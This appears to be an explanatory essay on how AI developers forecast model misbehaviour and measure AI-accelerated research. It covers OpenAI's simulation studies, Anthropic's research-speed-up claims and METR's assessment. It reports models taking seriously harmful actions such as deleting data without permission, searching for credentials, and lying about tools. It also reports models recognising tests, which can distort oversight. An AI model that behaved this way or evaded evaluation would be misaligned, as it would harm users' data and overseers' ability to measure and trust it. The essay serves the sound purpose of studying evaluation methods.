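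A more basic problem is that the simulation can miss rare harms. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including a case, yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten cases daily. Developers could sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for this when calculating the rate, but only if they know which conversations are risky. OpenAI therefore treats the simulation as a supplement to adversarial testing.

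The same grader also produces both the forecast and the outcome, so the study compares forecasts with measured rates, not true ones. Suppose a grader catches 80% of real cases and also wrongly flags 20 good replies in every 100,000:

| | True rate per 100,000 | Measured rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 28 |
| New model | 20 | 36 |

A simulation that forecast a rate of 36 for the new model would get a perfect error of 1 because it matches the measured rate, even though the true rate is 20. The measured rate has risen by less than a third even though the behaviour has become twice as common. False alarms matter much more here than in an ordinary test because nearly all the replies are good, so wrongly flagging even a tiny share of them can produce more false alarms than real cases.

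Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated earlier, but the graders are more accurate for some behaviours than others. OpenAI acknowledges that its grader for fabricated facts has lower precision, meaning that a larger share of what it flags is wrong. Correcting the rates would require expert labels for a sample of both flagged and unflagged replies. Several graders also use the model's written reasoning to judge whether it meant to deceive, and they would become less accurate if future models' reasoning revealed less.

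### Do models recognise the simulation?

Since a model's awareness of being tested can distort its behaviour, a simulation made from real conversations should have an advantage over invented scenarios. The researchers checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways:

| | Real use | Simulation | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate GPT-5.2 calls label the conversation a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
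| Reasoning mentions being in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning discusses graders or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The other tests ranged from invented scenarios about scheming to ordinary mathematics and coding benchmarks, and GPT-5.2 identified nearly all of them as tests when asked. It often relied on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called `solution.py`. It labelled simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled involved people who were informally testing ChatGPT or wanted help with schoolwork.

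This is strong evidence that chat simulations avoid the usual clues that a model is being tested, at least for GPT-5.2. It doesn't establish that later models will also fail to distinguish simulations from real use, and convincing simulations are harder to build when the model has to use tools.

### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent that edits code may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the developer wants to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another AI model to simulate the results of the tool calls.

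The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the model that simulates the tools the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and results, and read-only access to network services. They then showed a GPT-5.4 judge a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% with all of it, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

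The researchers had improved the simulator against this kind of judge over eight rounds, while also improving the judge's instructions, so a different judge might do better. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the figures were 42% for Sol's simulated sessions and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra's.

One forecast of how agents would behave matched what OpenAI saw in real use. In simulated coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously harmful actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI says its monitoring of real work inside the company found an increase of similar size. However, some of the sessions used in the simulation came from staff who were already working with an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this wasn't purely a forecast.

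OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger comparison on 54,218 internal tasks. The automatic monitor flagged a seriously harmful action in 34 of Astra's simulated sessions, 53% fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Assuming the two sets of flags are independent, the interval for the reduction is roughly 30% to 69%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did, which the overall figure doesn't show. OpenAI cautions that these results provide evidence about use inside the company but don't directly measure safety for customers.

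Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from a mixture of models, so Astra's rate in real work might also have been above 0.76%. Even so, the close match that the researchers found for GPT-5.2 in chat may not hold here. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, but this check would miss any awareness the models didn't write down.

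### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. People got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

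*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five OpenAI models and 19 behaviours. On a logarithmic scale, the WildChat rates correlated with the actual rates at 0.65, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rates. This is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to detect a doubling in a failure's rate. For six behaviours connected with agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Two thirds of the WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting, so they are a poor model of long sessions with tools.

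Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Public conversations can also be used to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 prompts through 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to check the responses for misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios and tests models on them. The two methods' rankings of these 11 models had a correlation of 0.97.

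The close agreement is surprising because the two tests are so different. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may largely reflect ordinary faults such as hallucination or poor judgement about refusals. The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

Neither ranking uses deployment data, so their agreement can't show that either one predicts how the other companies' models behave with real users. Those companies would have to check this against their own users' private conversations, which Williams and colleagues have encouraged them to do.

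## How well have a developer's measures of AI-assisted research held up?

OpenAI could check its forecasts because the forecast and the outcome were both rates of the same behaviour. During 2026, Anthropic tried to measure how much its own models were speeding up its research. This is much harder to check because nobody can observe the same year of research without AI, which would be the ideal comparison.

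Anthropic has set a safety threshold based on how much AI speeds up its research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. The company said in August that it had not reached the threshold, and in November that it had.

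Anthropic had four main kinds of evidence, and each would need its own external criterion:

| Measure | What it records | What it would have to be checked against |
|---|---|---|
| Task tests | How many set research tasks a model completes | How much of the researchers' real work the model could take over |
| Staff surveys | How much employees think AI helps them | What the same employees would achieve without AI |
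| Code volume | Lines of code that each contributor adds to the company's software | The research progress that the code produces |
| AECI | A model's place on a scale fitted to many benchmark scores | Ability on research work in general, including work that software can't grade |

### Task tests and a small survey

A test of research tasks is most informative while models fail it. A model that can't complete short, well-defined research engineering tasks can't replace the people who do that work every day. But passing the test doesn't show whether a model can choose a good question or recognise a misleading result. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated by August 2026, and the company rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before.

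Models still scored below the maximum on another test, which measures whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists scores of 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model called Model 2. To calibrate those scores, Anthropic would have to give Model 2 a sample of its researchers' real assignments and count how many of the results the researchers could use.

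Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a staff survey to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR concluded in a May review that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

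The surveys in Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, as METR has pointed out. In a survey that small, one answer can matter. If a company picked 18 employees at random and none of them thought a model could replace a junior researcher, about 15% of all its staff might still think so.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the risk report. It accepted the conclusion because its own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research and development in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. Anthropic was right about the risk from Opus 4.6, but its survey was weak evidence for that conclusion.

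METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research might speed up greatly while people still directed it, which could contribute to the same danger. A survey about whether a model can replace a researcher would not detect such a speed-up, however many people answered it.

### Faster work and more valuable work

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. It asked them separately about speed (how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more their work was worth to them, their team or their managers).

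Gains in speed and gains in value can differ widely. Suppose a researcher uses AI to finish a 40-hour analysis in 30 hours. She spends the other ten hours of her week building dashboards that would have taken 80 hours by hand. The dashboards are worth only as much to the project as four hours of her usual work. Without AI, the week's tasks would have taken 120 hours, so her speed has tripled, but the value of her week's work has risen only 10%, from 40 hours' worth to 44.

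The median respondent reported that AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. METR had designed two of the value questions to produce equivalent answers, but the answers differed. Respondents also thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027.

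Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial in which programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR also looked closely at seven people who had answered tenfold or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see the finished work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and keen users of AI may have been more likely to reply.

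Anthropic's staff gave a higher median estimate in March 2026, a fourfold gain in output, according to a note by METR's Thomas Kwa. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they now do with AI, many of which they would not have done without it. If so, their answers would be closer to the researcher's threefold gain than to her 10%.

METR recommends prioritizing managers or productivity researchers over individual employees in surveys, because their work is closer to deciding whether AI tools are worth the money. This might reduce the bias, but managers and researchers don't see what employees would have done without AI either.

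### Eight times as much code

A count of merged code doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of their own productivity. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa tried to work out how much more research this implied, using a standard formula from economics:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

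Here β is the share of time researchers spent on coding before they had AI. If that share was half, and the amount of other work hasn't changed, producing eight times as much code multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The assumption about other work is cautious, because AI probably helps with that too.

The formula fixes how easily code can substitute for other work, so Kwa tried different assumptions:

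| How easily code substitutes for other work | Implied coding speed-up per hour | Time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75-fold |
| Moderately | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83-fold |
| Easily | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91-fold |

The last column hardly changes. If code is of little use without more thinking, researchers will move their time away from coding, and only an enormous hourly speed-up could explain eight times the code. If code substitutes easily for thinking, they will code nearly all day, and a much smaller speed-up could explain the same increase. The near-perfect agreement is partly luck, because the effects cancel best when code output has grown by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to eight.

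The estimate is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa kept at 50% though he said he was very unsure of it. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, the gain would be 1.9-fold, and at 70% it would be 4.3-fold. The gain is more than twofold only if coding took up more than a third of their time.

A line of code may also be worth less than it used to be. In METR's first trial, programmers added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.57. If Anthropic's code has become wordier by the same factor, its real output has grown 4.4-fold instead of eightfold, and the gain in research falls to about 2.1. People may also be writing code that is barely useful, or writing it because they enjoy it. One reader replied to Kwa that AI lets people test more product ideas, but that good ones turn up about as often as before.

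Kwa estimated a gain of around 2.5-fold. He presents his assumptions and conclusion as his opinion and says others at METR disagree. Anthropic could settle part of the dispute with its own records, for example by having engineers judge how much useful work a sample of old and new code does.

Even if every researcher became 2.5 times as productive, progress wouldn't be 2.5 times as fast, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa cites a rough estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

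pace of research = researchers' output^0.55 × computing power^0.45

With computing power held constant, a 2.5-fold gain for researchers makes research about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take a 3.5-fold gain. Kwa's estimate therefore fits Anthropic's own statements. In April the company said that AI's effect was "well short of" a doubling. In August it said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The agreement is encouraging but not very informative, because plausible changes to β alone could put Kwa's figure above or below a doubling.

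### How a capabilities index works

Surveys and code counts describe the work that goes into research. The AECI is an attempt to measure the result, which is better models. It is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and an index of this kind rests on one equation:

expected score = logistic(slope × (model ability − benchmark difficulty))

METR uses the same curve for time horizons, but it measures difficulty by timing people. Epoch estimates everything on the right-hand side from the models' scores. The slope describes how sharply a benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Here are the expected scores of three invented models on two tests, both with a slope of 1:

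| | Easy test (difficulty 0) | Hard test (difficulty 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (ability 0) | 50% | 12% |
| Model B (ability 2) | 88% | 50% |
| Model C (ability 4) | 98% | 88% |

In practice, a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that come closest to reproducing the percentages. Model C scores only ten points more than B on the easy test, because that test is nearly saturated. The hard test separates them clearly, so C is still as far above B on the index as B is above A. An index can therefore track progress over several years, even though no single benchmark is useful for the whole period.

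The zero point and unit size of Epoch's index are arbitrary. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, notes that GPT-5 first scored 2.7 and now scores 150 because Epoch changed the scale. So it makes no sense to call one model 10% more capable than another because its score is 10% higher. But the ratio of two growth rates doesn't depend on the scale. If scores rise by 10 points a year and later by 19, multiplying every score by 50 changes those rates to 500 and 950, but the second is still 1.9 times the first.

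If the slope of the index over time doubles, models are gaining as many points in one year as they used to gain in two. This doesn't mean that the newest model is twice as capable as the one before or that employees get twice as much done, and it doesn't show what caused the faster gains.

### METR's assessment in November

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's staff examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of code and computing power, and staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews. It published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

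After October 2025, the AECI of Anthropic's models grew at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's broader judgement that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This wider range is more useful than the statistical interval, because the interval assumes that the AECI measures the right thing.

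The result depends partly on three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Including them raised the estimate from 1.7, the figure in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9. They also help distinguish a faster trend from a single jump. If the index normally rises 10 points a year, a one-time breakthrough worth 9 points and a lasting increase in pace could both produce a gain of 19 points that year. The next year's gain would be 10 points after the breakthrough, but 19 if the pace had increased. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at released models could still argue for a single jump with Mythos, but the later models make that hard to believe.

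METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. People still directed the research, mostly using AI as an assistant, so METR had been right in May to worry that research could accelerate before it was fully automated.

The staff polls suggested a much larger gain. In informal votes on Slack, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company. Greenblatt's formula supports this caution, since a true 12-fold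 gain would make research nearly four times as fast, which is above the top of METR's range.

Readers can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It also says that much of the hidden evidence is open to several interpretations. Most of the METR staff on the project, who had seen this evidence, came to believe in a rough doubling, but some disagreement remained.

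METR also says its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The acceleration could be smaller than it looks because the AECI focuses on tasks that are easy to verify, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. It could be larger because the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

On the same day, METR published a review of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic may still have been right to say in August that it was below a doubling, because the risk report described the position in mid-July and two of the three unreleased models finished training after that. A risk report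 can easily be out of date when the trend it describes is changing this fast.

### Anthropic's reply and its threshold

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said the size of the effect is hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR is worried about.

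That is a serious argument for withholding methods but a weaker one for withholding results, such as how the estimate changes when METR leaves out one benchmark or model. Even those results, though, could reveal something about where progress is coming from.

On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes such a speed-up or expects one. According to its amended S-1 filing, a document for investors in its planned share sale, the company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

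METR's figures help to explain this careful wording. Anthropic had earlier described the relevant change as a doubling attributable to AI. If research is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone has made it 1.8 times as fast. Using the AECI's figure of 1.9 instead of 2 gives about 1.7. Both results are a little short of a doubling, but every number is uncertain, so no one can be confident which side of the threshold Anthropic is on. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already, thezvi reports. The disagreement matters little for safety purposes, because the threshold applies on either view.

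### Does capability have a scale?

All the claims about a doubled pace assume that amounts of progress can be compared. Lewis argues that they can't, because AI capability has no interval scale. On an interval scale such as Celsius, a one-unit step always means the same amount, so the difference between 10 and 20 degrees is as large as the difference between 20 and 30. Benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another, but in Lewis's view they can't show how much better.

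Lewis's argument against the ECI begins with its logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the curve treats a rise from 27% to 50% as the same gain in ability as a rise from 88% to 95%. This equivalence comes from the choice of curve, not from the data. A straight line with its ends cut off fits benchmark scores about as well, and on that line the first gain would be more than three times the second. Lewis accepts that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad shape of Epoch's chart.

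Lewis considers it a bigger problem that people keep adding new benchmarks designed to separate the latest models. From 2024, many of the new ones tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as companies were releasing models trained in those skills. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration around then. Lewis suggests that some or all of it could come from the new tests, which on average separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. He calls his evidence far from conclusive, because the same pattern could appear if the models really had improved faster.

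Even a perfect scale of benchmark performance wouldn't show how useful a model is in research, because usefulness could rise faster or more slowly than the scale. For example, Lewis gives time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step between these two models would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Hardly anyone believes that, so people who use the horizon to measure progress have to convert it to some other scale, and the data don't determine which one.

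Here is what that freedom does to a doubled slope, with invented numbers:

| Best model in October | Index | Scale P | Scale Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 2024 | 110 | 20 | 11 |
| 2025 | 120 | 30 | 13 |
| 2026 | 140 | 40 | 23 |
| Last year's gain divided by the year before's | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The models rank in the same order on all three scales. If only that order is meaningful, we can't use the index to determine whether the pace of progress doubled, stayed the same or increased fivefold.

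Scale P looks contrived, though. To remove the acceleration, it has to make each index point count for half as much from exactly the level that models had reached when the acceleration began. Stretching the scale smoothly could straighten a gently curving trend, but it couldn't remove a sudden bend. A change in the mix of benchmarks could produce a sudden bend, so METR and Anthropic most need to rule out that explanation. They could refit the AECI using only tests that Anthropic ran both before and after October 2025, and see whether the bend remains.

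Several of METR's conclusions don't need an interval scale. METR found that Anthropic's newest internal models do better on the benchmarks than its earlier ones, and that people still direct the research and use AI heavily. It also found that training compute, which is measured in real units, didn't start growing faster. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times.

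The claim of a doubling is supported only for the AECI. The estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration is weaker still, because the size of the acceleration depends on the scale, and scale P shows none. Anthropic's threshold of "two years of progress in one" also has no definite meaning until the company says how it measures progress.

One way to measure a doubling in the pace of progress is to hold performance fixed and track the computing power needed to reach it. Suppose the computing power needed to match a particular older model fell to a third each year until October 2025, then to a ninth over the following year. Anthropic would have made two years of efficiency gains in one, and measuring this wouldn't require deciding how much capability a benchmark point represents. This would cover only efficiency, not what the best models can do, and as Lewis points out, a tenfold gain in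 efficiency doesn't make a model ten times as capable. METR had access to Anthropic's historical data on the efficiency of its algorithms, so Anthropic has at least some of the records it would need.
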